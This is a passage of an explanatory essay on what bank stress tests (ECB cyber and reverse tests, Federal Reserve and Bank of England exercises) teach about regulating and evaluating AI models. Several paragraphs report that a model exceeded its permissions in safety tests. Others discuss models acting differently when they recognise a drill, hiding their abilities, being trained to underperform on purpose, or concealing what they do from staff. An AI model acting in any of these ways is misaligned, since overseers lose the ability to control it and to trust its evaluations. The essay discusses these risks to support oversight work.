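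Legal liability could narrow the difference. If courts made developers pay for harm their models help cause, a reserve could compensate some victims, and developers would have more reason to be careful because their own money would be at risk. But the reserve might have to be enormous. OpenAI's definition of severe harm starts at hundreds of billions of dollars, and the combined hypothetical losses of all 32 banks in the Federal Reserve's 2026 stress test were $708 billion.

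## The European Central Bank's cyber and reverse tests: stress testing without the usual loss calculation

If an attacker destroys the database of customers' accounts, even a bank with plenty of capital cannot tell its customers how much money they have. In 2024 the European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the largest banks in the euro area, tested whether banks could recover from this kind of attack, without projecting their losses. In its 2026 test, it set the loss in advance and asked the banks what could cause it.

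EU law requires the ECB to run a stress test every year. Every second year it takes part in a conventional test of banks across the EU. In the other years it picks a topic, such as climate risk in 2022, and the cyber and reverse tests both come from those years.

### A test that starts after the defences have failed

In January 2024 the ECB told 109 banks to assume that all their preventive measures had failed and a cyberattack had severely damaged their core systems' databases. It did not ask how likely this was. Anneli Tuominen, a member of the ECB's supervisory board, explains in *Enhancing banks' resilience against cyber threats* (Tuominen, 2024) that nobody can realistically prevent every attack, so the ECB tested only how banks would respond and recover.

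Bank regulators also use penetration tests, in which hired attackers search a live system for weaknesses. *Cyber risk stress testing for banks* (Baudino, 2026) treats penetration tests and cyber stress tests as complementary. Most testing of AI models resembles a penetration test, because the examiner looks for dangerous things the model can do. A cyber stress test starts from the assumption that such a search has missed something.

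According to the ECB (2024), each bank had to show that it could activate its crisis plans, inform customers and the police, work out which services the attack had affected, and find workarounds to keep operating. The bank then had to show that it could restore its data from backups and get the affected systems running again.

All the banks sent documents and answered a questionnaire, which had 395 items according to *Disciplining digital risk* (Abidi, Gambacorta and colleagues, 2026). The ECB checked 28 of the banks more closely. Those banks had to actually restore critical systems from backups and provide evidence that the recovery had worked, and supervisors visited them.

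A real recovery attempt can reveal problems that a questionnaire would miss. For example, a bank may write that it can restore last night's backup within six hours, but its staff may find when they try that copying the data takes ten hours, or that the backup also contains the attacker's software. For the other 81 banks, the ECB relied largely on what they wrote about themselves. The ECB automatically included the euro area's globally important banks among the 28 that attempted a recovery, so the 28 were not a random sample and their results may not hold for the rest.

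### Judging a recovery

In the cyber test, supervisors looked at whether a bank could restore its services within a set time and meet the recovery objectives it had chosen for itself. The test had no pass mark and no equivalent of the CET1 ratio. Baudino notes that cyber tests lack a single quantitative indicator and that balance-sheet measures do not suit them.

The ECB concluded that banks had plans for response and recovery but needed to improve them. Several banks had material weaknesses, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Claims Journal (2024). The ECB wanted banks, for example, to properly assess their dependence on outside technology companies and adequately estimate how much a cyberattack would cost them. So it still considered losses relevant, even though it had decided it could test recovery without them.

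Cyprus Mail's *ECB's cyber security test shows room for improvement for banks* (2024) reports that the ECB named no banks and gave few details, to avoid helping hackers. An outsider can trace Capital One's result in the Federal Reserve's test almost line by line, but cannot find out how many of the 28 banks in the ECB's test restored their systems on time.

The Bank of England has a more explicit standard. In 2021 its Financial Policy Committee decided that the financial system should be able to make payments by the end of the day they are due. *Thematic findings from the 2022 cyber stress test* (Breeden and Mackinnon, 2023) describes an exercise that explored what would happen if firms missed this deadline. In the scenario, an attacker with help from an insider changes payee details at two firms to redirect payments. Participating firms worked through the scenario on paper, and the exercise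 was not pass or fail.

A deadline is easy to measure, but meeting it is not always the right aim. A bank that restarts payments before correcting the payees' details could send more money to the thieves. The committee had already recognised that rushing to recover might sometimes do more harm than missing the deadline, and the exercise reinforced that view. In March 2023 the committee revised the standard to allow for such cases, and for firms that cannot recover until somebody else does. Breeden and Mackinnon also urge banks to prepare ways of limiting the harm while payments are down, such as emergency cash or larger overdrafts.

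In 2024 the Bank of England ran another voluntary exercise, on settling transactions between financial firms. Its three versions involved a suspected attack, a confirmed attack and a longer attack. The trade publication FIN reports that participants were good at modelling scenarios and responding to them, but did not fully understand the committee's standard or how a disruption could threaten the wider system. The latest exercise began in April 2026 and covers a failure at a cloud computing provider. The Bank of England's *Cyber and Operational Resilience Stress Test (CORST)* gives summer 2027 as the date for the findings.

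### Pressure without a capital formula

The ECB used the results of the cyber test in its annual review of each bank, where it can set a binding capital requirement and recommend that the bank hold more. When it launched the test, the ECB (2024) promised that the results would not affect the recommendation. Supervisors had no formula for converting a slow recovery into an amount of capital, but Abidi and colleagues point out that serious deficiencies could still lead to a higher binding requirement later.

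The test seems to have led banks to spend more on cybersecurity. Abidi and colleagues found in confidential ECB data that this spending rose by about 45 percent on average after the ECB first announced the test in March 2023. They also estimated how much each bank would be expected to spend, given its risks, finances and other characteristics, and classified the half that fell furthest short in 2020 and 2021 as laggards. After the announcement, the laggards' spending rose by 81 percent relative to the other banks'. The increase was concentrated among the laggards that supervisors examined most intensively.

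The 45 percent figure is a simple before-and-after comparison, so it includes the effects of everything else that happened in those years. Cyberattacks were becoming more common, and banks were preparing for an EU law on digital resilience that applied from January 2025. The comparison with other banks removes influences that affected all banks equally, but the new law may well have required more from banks that had spent too little. The researchers, three of whom work at the ECB, checked for other explanations and still attribute the difference to the test.

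Their evidence that scrutiny was the cause is weaker, because they measured scrutiny partly by how serious the supervisors' findings were, and banks with serious findings also had more to repair. Higher spending also does not prove that a bank can recover faster. In *Cyber risk and bank supervision*, Abidi, Gambacorta and colleagues report that laggards had fewer significant incidents after the test, but acknowledge that banks' incentives to report incidents may have changed at the same time.

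### Choosing the loss first

A conventional stress test starts with a scenario and calculates the fall in capital. A reverse stress test starts with the fall and looks for a scenario that would produce it. In the ECB's *Geopolitical risk reverse stress test of euro area banks* (2026), 110 banks each had to find a scenario *s* that satisfied this condition:

starting CET1 ratio − CET1 ratio under *s* ≥ 3 percentage points

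Many different scenarios can cause the required fall in the CET1 ratio. The example bank from the beginning has $10 of capital, $80 in loans to companies and a CET1 ratio of 12.5 percent, which the scenario must reduce to 9.5 percent. A war might cut off the borrowers' energy supply and cause the bank to lose $2.65 on bad loans, leaving it with $7.35 of capital and $77.35 of loans. Or interest rates might fall so far that the bank's income no longer covers its costs. If it loses $2.40 that way, it has $7.60 of capital and still has $80 of loans. The ratio is 9.5 percent in both cases.

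The ECB based the 3 points on past crises. Over the last 15 to 20 years, when a banking sector in the EU lost capital in a given year, its ratio typically fell by about 2.25 to 2.5 points. The 3 points were a minimum, and about a fifth of the banks chose a larger fall.

Each bank wrote the geopolitical scenario it considered most relevant to its business, and could not assume new government help. The scenarios covered events such as wars, sanctions, interrupted supply chains and cyberattacks, and about a quarter of the banks included a conflict in the Middle East. Because the banks wrote the scenarios, the ECB did not have to think of all these dangers itself, or choose one for a bank whose customers faced a different one.

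But each bank still had to calculate its losses to find out whether its scenario lowered its capital ratio by 3 percentage points, and it might have to adjust the scenario several times to reach that target. With reverse testing, the supervisor doesn't have to list every scenario, but the test still requires a record of exposures, a model of losses and a common unit, which is capital.

The banks' models varied in quality. Some banks needed much larger shocks than others to lose 3 points. The ECB warns that if a bank needs an implausibly severe shock, its assets may be very safe, or its model may not be sensitive enough to shocks. In some scenarios, loan losses moved in an unexpected direction, or the calculation had no clear connection to the loans most exposed to the events described.

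Many banks also neglected the link between losing capital and running out of cash, which was fatal for Silicon Valley Bank. At the start, the median bank's easily sold assets covered 186 percent of its projected cash needs over 30 days of stress. After a year of its own scenario, they still covered 163 percent, well above the minimum of 100 percent. Several banks assumed a large loss of capital but projected hardly any strain on their cash.

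The ECB asked the banks how they would limit the damage. Among other measures, 59 percent would suspend or cut dividends, 40 percent would sell loans or other assets, and 22 percent would raise new capital. Any one bank might manage to sell its assets, but if 40 percent of them try to sell in the same crisis, buyers will pay less. The ECB could see this problem only because it had collected all the banks' plans.

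In their scenarios, 86 of the 110 banks expected disruption from cyberattacks. The ECB asked banks to describe this kind of operational risk separately and did not count it towards the 3 points. As in 2024, the results will not change the recommended capital, but poor work could affect a bank's binding requirement through the ECB's assessment of how well the bank is run.

### Recovery drills for AI developers

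An AI regulator could copy the cyber test by assuming that a developer's safeguards have failed. Suppose an AI agent has been deleting a company's customer records for three hours. The regulator could measure how long the staff take to notice, how long they need to cut off the agent's access, and how many records they can restore. It could send a questionnaire to every developer and run live drills at a few.

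Such a drill doesn't need a complete list of the model's abilities or an estimate of how likely the failure is. Its results would be measured in minutes and records, and wouldn't need to be added to other kinds of harm. They could also supply one of the missing inputs in Nagaraj and Lee's formula, the share of damage a company can notice in time and repair.

The cyber test works partly because a bank loses customers and income while its systems are down, so its managers, like its supervisors, want it to recover. The bank can also show that it has recovered by checking its restored data against other records. Breeden and Mackinnon expect payment systems to be a key source of clean data for these checks.

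Neither condition is certain for AI. If a criminal steals a copy of a model's weights, the developer can restore its own service within an hour, but the criminal still has the copy. If someone uses the model to make a virus, the developer has no backup that would undo the harm. Most of the harm would fall on other people, so the developer would also have less reason than a bank to pay for a good recovery plan.

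Quickly shutting down an agent that follows instructions does not show that staff could stop one that conceals what it is doing. A model may also behave differently if it recognises the drill. Testers could have a human attacker control the agent, or train a model to resist, much as researchers trained models to hide their abilities. The drill would then show how the developer copes with that particular opponent.

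### Working backwards from a harm

Nagaraj and Lee already use a kind of reverse test when they look for the easiest attack that would break one of their limits. The ransomware calculation can also run backwards, starting from an outcome to avoid, such as $1 billion in ransoms a year. That would take 10,000 payments of $100,000. The ten gangs in the rough version together make only 2,000 attempts a year, so AI could not cause this outcome just by making them better at breaking in. It would also have to create more gangs, let each gang attack many more companies, or raise the ransoms. An evaluator worried about this outcome should therefore test whether a model can run many attacks at once, which a score on single exercises does not measure.

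This works without a common unit, because the evaluator can choose a separate bad outcome for each kind of harm. It is harder for biological weapons, where nobody has a comparable formula. An evaluator could still list the steps a weapon would require, identify which ones currently stop people, and test models on those.

A bank knows its scenario is severe enough when its model calculates a fall of 3 points. An AI evaluator who imagines a route to a thousand deaths often cannot calculate whether it would cause them, and cannot test it. If the evaluator finds no route, the AI model may be safe, or the evaluator may not have thought of the right attack. The same ambiguity arises when a bank can reach the 3-point fall only with an implausibly severe shock.

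## Which lessons of bank stress testing hold without a loss figure

Bank supervisors do many useful things in a stress test besides calculating losses. They give every bank the same scenario, have their own staff check the work, and decide in advance what will happen to a bank that does badly. An AI regulator could copy some of these practices even if nobody can put a dollar figure on the harm a model might do. Other practices depend on the loss calculation. The test for each practice is whether it would still work without a record of exposures, a way to calculate losses from a scenario, a common unit, or a buffer that absorbs the loss.

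### What people have learned from bank tests

In her report for Microsoft, Judge emphasizes that regulators were willing to make the first US stress test, in 2009, rigorous because the Treasury already had money to rescue any bank that turned out to be weak. Without a way to contain the consequences, she argues, regulators hesitate to run a public test that might reveal bad news.

The Microsoft project to which Judge contributed compared eight fields. Its organisers contrast strict testing before approval, as in aviation and medicine, with bank stress testing and cybersecurity, where a test may mainly provide insight into risks. That fits the European Central Bank's cyber test better than the Federal Reserve's stress test, which has set capital requirements since 2020. The organisers also want tests in any field to define precisely what they measure, follow standard procedures and give results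 that people can interpret. Of these, only interpreting the results becomes much harder without a loss figure, because a test score alone gives little indication of harm.

Governments also run stress tests that produce no loss figure. *Stress Testing Governance* (2022) cites Pentagon war games and the full-scale emergency exercise that a federal rule requires major American airports to hold at least every three years.

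The years before 2008 show why it matters who does the testing. Banks that created mortgage securities paid the agencies that rated them, and the agencies advised the banks on how to build securities that would earn high ratings. The regulator of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac depended each year on Congress, which the two companies lobbied heavily. An AI evaluator could face similar problems if developers pay for its work, or if they know its tests well enough to train a model to pass them.

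### Nine lessons and what they need

In this table, "yes" means that the lesson cannot work without that element.

| Lesson | Record of exposures | Loss model | Common unit | Absorbing buffer | Verdict for AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give every firm the same test | No | No | No | No | Holds |
| Have independent staff run the test | No | No | No | No | Holds |
| Let outsiders challenge the method | No | No | No | No | Holds |
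| Assume the worse where evidence is missing | No | No | No | No | Holds, most easily when the precaution is cheap |
| Have a remedy ready before testing | No | No | No | No | Holds, with a different remedy |
| Set one pass mark for the whole firm | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Becomes separate thresholds with margins |
| Add results across harms or firms | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Fails |
| Offset a weakness with a strength elsewhere | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Fails |
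| Size the remedy to the shortfall | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Fails, though rough grades are possible |

Several of these judgments are debatable, and a practice that still works without a loss figure may work less well for AI evaluations than for banks.

### The same test for every developer

If each developer chooses its own tests, it can pick ones that suit its model, and nobody can compare the results. A regulator can prevent this, without estimating harm, by setting the same tasks, harness and budget for everyone. But the same conditions may suit one company's model much better than another's, as happened when GPT-6 Astra played the ARC-AGI-3 games.

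The Federal Reserve adopted a partial answer to a similar problem when it finalised changes to its stress test on September 30, 2026 (Federal Reserve, 2026). The vote was six to one, according to *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios* (Campbell, 2026). TNOnline's *BC dos EUA encerra alterações para elevar transparência e responsabilidade* reports that banks with large trading portfolios will face two different market shocks every year. For each bank, the Fed will use the shock that causes the larger loss.

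An AI regulator could run every model on the same two harnesses and use the higher score, which would still give every developer the same test. The regulator would only have to compare two scores on the same tasks, so it would not need to convert either into an estimate of harm.

It would also be a mistake to copy the Fed's new rule that, from 2028, averages a bank's results from its two most recent annual tests. The Fed expects its rule changes as a whole to cut year-to-year swings in capital requirements by about half. A bank usually has many of the same loans from one year to the next, so last year's result is still informative. But if a developer's old model scores 20 on a hacking test and its new one scores 80, the average of 50 describes neither model.

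A common test also has to stay relevant as conditions change. Judge's summary on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, *Stress Testing During a Pandemic* (2020), lists robustness, relevance and disclosure as the conditions for a useful test during a crisis. In *Stress Testing During Times of War* (2020), Judge adds that the 2009 results helped because they gave investors information they lacked. If the Fed had published only what investors had already worked out, the results would have had almost no value. An AI test on which every leading model scores close to 100 percent has the same weakness.

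Supervisors can explore new dangers without basing requirements on the results. In *Preserving the Dynamism and Credibility of Stress Testing* (Barr, 2025), Fed governor Michael Barr recalls that the Fed has tried extra scenarios, such as high inflation in a weak economy and the failure of large financial companies outside the banking system. These did not affect any bank's capital requirement. An AI regulator could similarly test an unfamiliar ability before deciding what score should cause concern.

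### Testers who do not work for the company

In 2009, supervisors reviewed the data and assumptions behind the banks' own loss estimates, and Barr considers that review essential to the test's credibility. An independent AI tester needs access to the model, preferably including a version without safeguards, along with time, skilled staff and a computing budget. The tester can use all of these without knowing how much loss a successful attack would cause.

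The greater obstacle is that evaluators lack legal power. A bank has to give its supervisor data, whereas METR needed OpenAI's approval to publish its report on GPT-5.6 Sol. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025), which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, partly closes this gap. It requires signatories to have independent external evaluators test the most capable models, in addition to running their own tests. A developer can skip the external evaluation if the model is similar to, and at least as safe as, one that has already gone through the process, or if an early search finds no qualified evaluator.

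The developer still appoints the evaluators, so the code does not remove the conflict of interest that affected credit rating agencies. A regulator could instead choose the evaluators and pay them from a fee on all developers. Evaluators could then report alarming findings without risking their next contract.

Independent tests should not replace a company's own tests. *DFAST monoculture is its own test* quotes Bill Dudley, who was president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, on this point in 2011. He said that supervisors who only told banks exactly how to do a test would be like a parent who shows a child how to solve every homework problem and never finds out whether the child can do it alone. An AI developer uses its models internally before any outside institute sees them, so it must be able to find problems by itself.

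### Publishing the method but not the questions

Outsiders have helped correct the Fed's calculations, as Morgan Stanley did with two of its arguments, and they can do so more easily when the supervisor explains its method. The Federal Reserve (2025) proposed to publish each model's equations, variables and coefficients, along with its assumptions and limitations, the reasons for its design, and the alternatives. The equivalent for an AI test would be to describe the harness, the budget, the number of attempts and the scoring rule, and to list the abilities that nobody tested.

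Banks had demanded this kind of openness for years. Covas (2024) complained to Congress that the Fed withheld important details of its models and changed its tests every year without inviting public comment, despite the tests' large effects on banks and the economy. In December 2024, bank trade associations sued the Fed over the issue. Barr opposed the changes that followed and cast the dissenting vote in 2026. He compares full disclosure to handing out the questions before an exam.

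Barr's best evidence is a trick that some banks used in the late 2010s. A bank that would lose $10 billion in the Fed's scenario could spend $50 million on options that pay $3 billion if share prices halve in the next three months. The options are cheap because investors think such a crash very unlikely. Share prices halve that quickly in the test, so the bank's projected loss drops to about $7 billion. But a real recession might develop over a year, and the bank would have to keep buying new options as their price rose sharply. Barr reports that such hedges cut projected losses by billions of dollars at some banks before supervisors stopped the practice.

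The Bank Policy Institute, a research and lobbying group for large banks, calls worries about gaming "misplaced or significantly overstated". Its members would benefit from lower requirements, so its view should be treated with some caution. The hedges do not settle the matter in Barr's favour either. Banks were able to devise them while the Fed still kept much of its models secret, because they only had to know that the next scenario would be another deep recession. Secrecy therefore did not prevent gaming, although full disclosure would probably make it easier and more precise.

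AI testers can publish their methods with less risk than the Fed can. A bank that knows the Fed's formula can apply it to its own loans and largely work out its result in advance. An AI tester can publish its method but keep the tasks secret. Other researchers can then check the procedure with their own tasks, and developers cannot train a model on the exact questions. The tester could release old tasks when it replaces them, so that outsiders can look for faulty ones.

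Secret tasks would not stop every kind of cheating. Banks want to appear strong, but a developer facing a capability threshold may want its model to appear weak. It could train the model to do badly on a whole subject, such as virology, without seeing any of the questions. To catch this, testers would need fine-tuning and the other methods for finding hidden abilities.

Public comment also has a bias that Barr describes as a one-way ratchet. Banks object when a model overestimates their losses, but they have no reason to point out where it underestimates them. If the Fed accepts the valid objections, it will mostly correct overestimates, and capital requirements will drift down. An AI developer would similarly challenge a finding that its model is dangerous but not one that it is harmless. A regulator that wants balanced criticism should therefore give access to people who will argue that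 a test missed something.

### Treating missing evidence as bad news

When a bank's data are deficient, the Fed assumes a high loss rate. OpenAI has applied the same principle without a loss rate. In February 2026, it wrote in the GPT-5.3-Codex system card that it was treating the model as "High" in cybersecurity as a precaution. In August, OpenAI said it could not rule out the "Critical" level for the unreleased Astra (Reuters, *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*, 2026). It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its strengthened controls. On September 1, OpenAI classified Astra as its first model at the Critical cyber level.

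In Astra's case, OpenAI would have lost several weeks of protection if it had waited for a firm conclusion. One case cannot show how often such precautions are necessary. But to follow the rule, a developer only has to rank the levels from less to more dangerous and choose the higher one when in doubt, without knowing how much worse it is.

The cost of the precaution does matter. Suppose a developer can add safeguards for $10 million and believes there is a 1 percent chance that they will prevent a disaster. The safeguards are worth buying if the disaster would cost more than:

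$10 million / 1% = $1 billion

OpenAI's definition of severe harm starts at hundreds of billions of dollars, so the developer can justify the safeguards without a precise estimate. If the precaution is instead to halt development at a cost of $10 billion, the break-even loss at a 1 percent chance of disaster rises to $1 trillion. The decision then depends on whether the chance is really 1 percent and how bad the disaster would be. Assuming the worse is therefore easier to defend when it leads to extra monitoring than when it leads to a long halt, and someone has to compare, at least roughly, the cost of the precaution with the cost of the disaster.

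The Fed's rule also gives banks a reason to improve their records, since better data can lower their requirement. A precautionary classification gives developers a similar reason to improve their evidence only if better evidence could lower the classification. If no test could rule out an ability, a developer that has already paid for safeguards gains nothing by investigating further, and might use the precaution as an excuse to stop testing. A regulator could avoid this by stating in advance which tests, at which budgets, would be enough to clear a model.

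### From one pass mark to separate thresholds

The Fed can judge a bank by one capital ratio because the bank's losses and income are all in dollars. An AI regulator can instead set a threshold for each dangerous ability and require the model to stay below every one of them:

*score + margin < threshold*, for each ability

The margin is added to the model's score to allow for what the test may have missed. Suppose the threshold for hacking is 60 and the model scores 45. With a margin of 10, the total is 55, still below the threshold. With a margin of 20, it would be 65, and the developer would have to add safeguards.

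The EU's code of practice requires developers to define measurable tiers of model capability for each of the main risks, including chemical and biological weapons and cyberattacks. At least one tier must be above the model's current level. The developer must then apply a safety margin that allows for improvements after the test, for tests that failed to bring out the model's full ability, and for safeguards that people might get around.

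The code also requires developers to use state-of-the-art elicitation methods, which may include larger computing budgets, better tools and fine-tuning. Their efforts must at least match what likely misusers could realistically do. A hacking test with a small computing budget and a poor harness would fall short if real criminals had access to better resources.

The code does not specify how large the margin should be, and the evidence suggests very different sizes. In the AI Security Institute's study, using ten times as many tokens raised the average score on hard mathematics problems by 11.7 points. Astra's best ARC-AGI-3 scores differed by 37.2 points between harnesses. If a model scores 45 and the threshold is 60, adding a margin of 11.7 leaves it below the threshold, while adding 37.2 puts it far above. These figures come from tests of mathematics and games, so neither is a recommended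 margin for hacking or biology.

A regulator could estimate a margin by retesting last year's models with this year's harnesses and budgets and recording how much each score rose. If nine out of ten rose by less than 25 points, 25 would be a reasonable margin for the next model, though its score could rise by more. The European Central Bank similarly based its 3-point fall in capital on past crises. This calculation requires only scores on the same test, not an estimate of deaths or dollars.

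The code calls for developers to judge whether each risk and the overall risk are acceptable, but it has no formula for combining risks that have separate thresholds. A model slightly below four thresholds may be more worrying than one slightly below a single threshold and far below the rest. The regulator can examine a model more closely when several results are just below the thresholds, but it cannot calculate when those results together amount to a failure.

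### Why AI results do not add up or cancel out

Scores for hacking and virology have no common unit, so a regulator cannot add them as the Fed adds losses on credit cards and company loans. The Fed can also add the losses of 32 banks to estimate roughly how much capital the whole system would lose in one recession. Adding results across AI developers is a further problem, because the total danger depends on how far their systems share the same weakness. In a chapter on groups of agents that all use the same model, Nagaraj and Lee conclude that adding more agents never removes the risk from a shared fault, and they recommend limiting how much everyone depends on any one model.

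Suppose ten hospitals each use an AI agent with a 1 percent chance of a serious failure this year. Whether or not the agents share a model, we expect 0.1 failures in total. The chance that all ten fail is practically zero if they use ten unrelated models, but it could be as high as 1 percent if they use one model with a fault that affects every copy. An inspector who tested each hospital's agent separately could get the same ten results in both cases. Banks can also fail together, but the Fed's scenario applies the same recession to all of them, so its projection includes much of this effect.

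Offsetting fails for a related reason. In the Fed's test, Synchrony's revenue made up for the highest loss rate, dollar for dollar. Suppose a model scores 70 for biology and 10 for hacking, and the threshold for each is 50. Its poor hacking does not make it less useful to someone who wants to make a biological virus, but a regulator who looked only at the average of 40 would let it through.

Strengths can partly make up for weaknesses when both concern the same harm. If a model sometimes answers dangerous questions about viruses, a second system that checks its answers may block most of the dangerous ones. A developer can count how many dangerous answers get through with and without the second system. The two counts can be compared because they measure the same thing, but they give no information about other harms.

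### The $75 billion shortfall of 2009

In early 2009, investors distrusted the largest American banks because they could not tell how much more the banks would lose on mortgages. Regulators tested 19 of these banks against a recession worse than forecasters expected. Barr, who was then at the Treasury, recounts that ten of them had to raise a total of $75 billion within six months. Nine of the ten raised the money from private sources.

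Judge cites research showing that investors had a good idea of which banks were short of capital before the results came out, but did not know how large the shortfalls were. The most useful result was therefore the size of each shortfall, which an AI test cannot reproduce. Once a bank and its investors knew that it needed, say, $5 billion, they could decide whether to provide it.

The government backed the test with public money. By January 2009 the Treasury had used $294 billion of its $700 billion, mostly to put capital into banks. If a bank could not raise the capital it needed, the government could supply the rest, which gave investors less reason to abandon a bank that failed the test.

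Judge uses Europe's 2010 bank stress tests to show that a test helps only if people believe it. Regulators tested 91 banks and disclosed the results for each one, but she reports that financial markets hardly reacted. Several of the banks that passed ran into trouble later.

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra that it had planned for October, according to Reuters in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). In internal safety tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was permitted to do.

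OpenAI could retrain the model, reduce its permissions or add monitoring, and then test it again. But it could not measure how far the model fell short on "staying within limits" or calculate beforehand how much retraining would be enough, and retraining may introduce a new problem. A bank that is $5 billion short can stop once it has raised $5 billion, whereas a developer has to keep testing until it is convinced the problem is fixed, and it may still be wrong.

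Who pays for a bad result also differs. In 2009, a regulator did the testing and taxpayers stood ready to pay. OpenAI tested its own model and lost the revenue from a planned release. A developer in that position has an incentive to test less thoroughly. The decision was presumably easier for OpenAI because customers could still use the earlier Astra. A company with no other good model, or one about to run out of money, would find the same result much harder to accept.

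Judge's lesson therefore applies to AI, but with a different remedy. Before a test starts, someone needs the authority and means to act on a bad result, which for a model usually means being able to delay, restrict or withdraw it. These options are strongest before release. Once anyone can download a model's weights, the developer can no longer withdraw every copy, so later testing may reveal a danger that nobody can contain.

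Even for banks, some critics oppose tying the remedy exactly to the shortfall. Barr wants to stop using the stress test to set each bank's buffer. Most banks outside the largest group would have a fixed buffer of 2.5 percent, and the largest would have additional requirements, such as for their trading. Supervisors could then change the test freely and use it to learn about risks. He accepts that capital requirements would fit individual banks less closely, and he would keep the power to impose a special requirement in exceptional cases.

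An AI regulator could adopt a similar division. Every model above a certain level of ability would need a fixed set of safeguards, and tests would show where a particular model needed more. The regulator would not have to pretend that a score determines exactly how strong the safeguards should be, but some developers would have to add safeguards that their models do not need.

### Restricted access as a graded remedy

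Between shelving a model and releasing it to everyone, a developer can limit its use to people inside the company or extend it to selected outsiders. OpenAI gave only a small group of testers Astra's full cyber capabilities, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). The version for the general public refuses advanced cyber requests.

The chance of misuse rises with the number of users. For a rough calculation, suppose each user has a small chance *q*, say 1 in 100,000, of both wanting to do serious harm and being able to do it with the model. By the formula that Nagaraj and Lee apply to an agent's steps, the chance of at least one such user is about 1 percent among 1,000 users, 63 percent among 100,000, and almost 100 percent among a million. Checking users' identities and reasons for access can also reduce *q*. Restricting access is therefore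 a graded remedy, because stricter limits reduce the chance of misuse.

A regulator still cannot size this remedy to a shortfall. It can say that 1,000 users are safer than 100,000, but it cannot show that 1,000 are few enough, because nobody knows *q* and one user with a stolen account could do more damage than a hundred amateurs. The calculation also leaves out the benefits of access. If a model is good at finding flaws in software, limiting access takes its help away from the security staff who would have fixed those flaws.

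The remedy also depends on the kind of problem. Restricting access helps against people who want to misuse a model. But GPT-6.1 Astra itself reportedly exceeded its permissions, which it could do while working for an honest customer or for OpenAI's own staff. Having fewer users would reduce the chances of this, but checking who they are would help little. Limiting the model's tools and permissions would address the problem more directly.

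A developer could open access in stages and check for misuse at each one. Suppose it admits 100 organisations, monitors them perfectly and finds no misuse. If 3 percent of such organisations would misuse the model, the developer would still have almost a 5 percent chance of finding none. It therefore cannot confidently rule out a rate of about 3 percent. If it then admits 1,000 organisations, as many as 30 might misuse the model, or more if its monitoring is imperfect.
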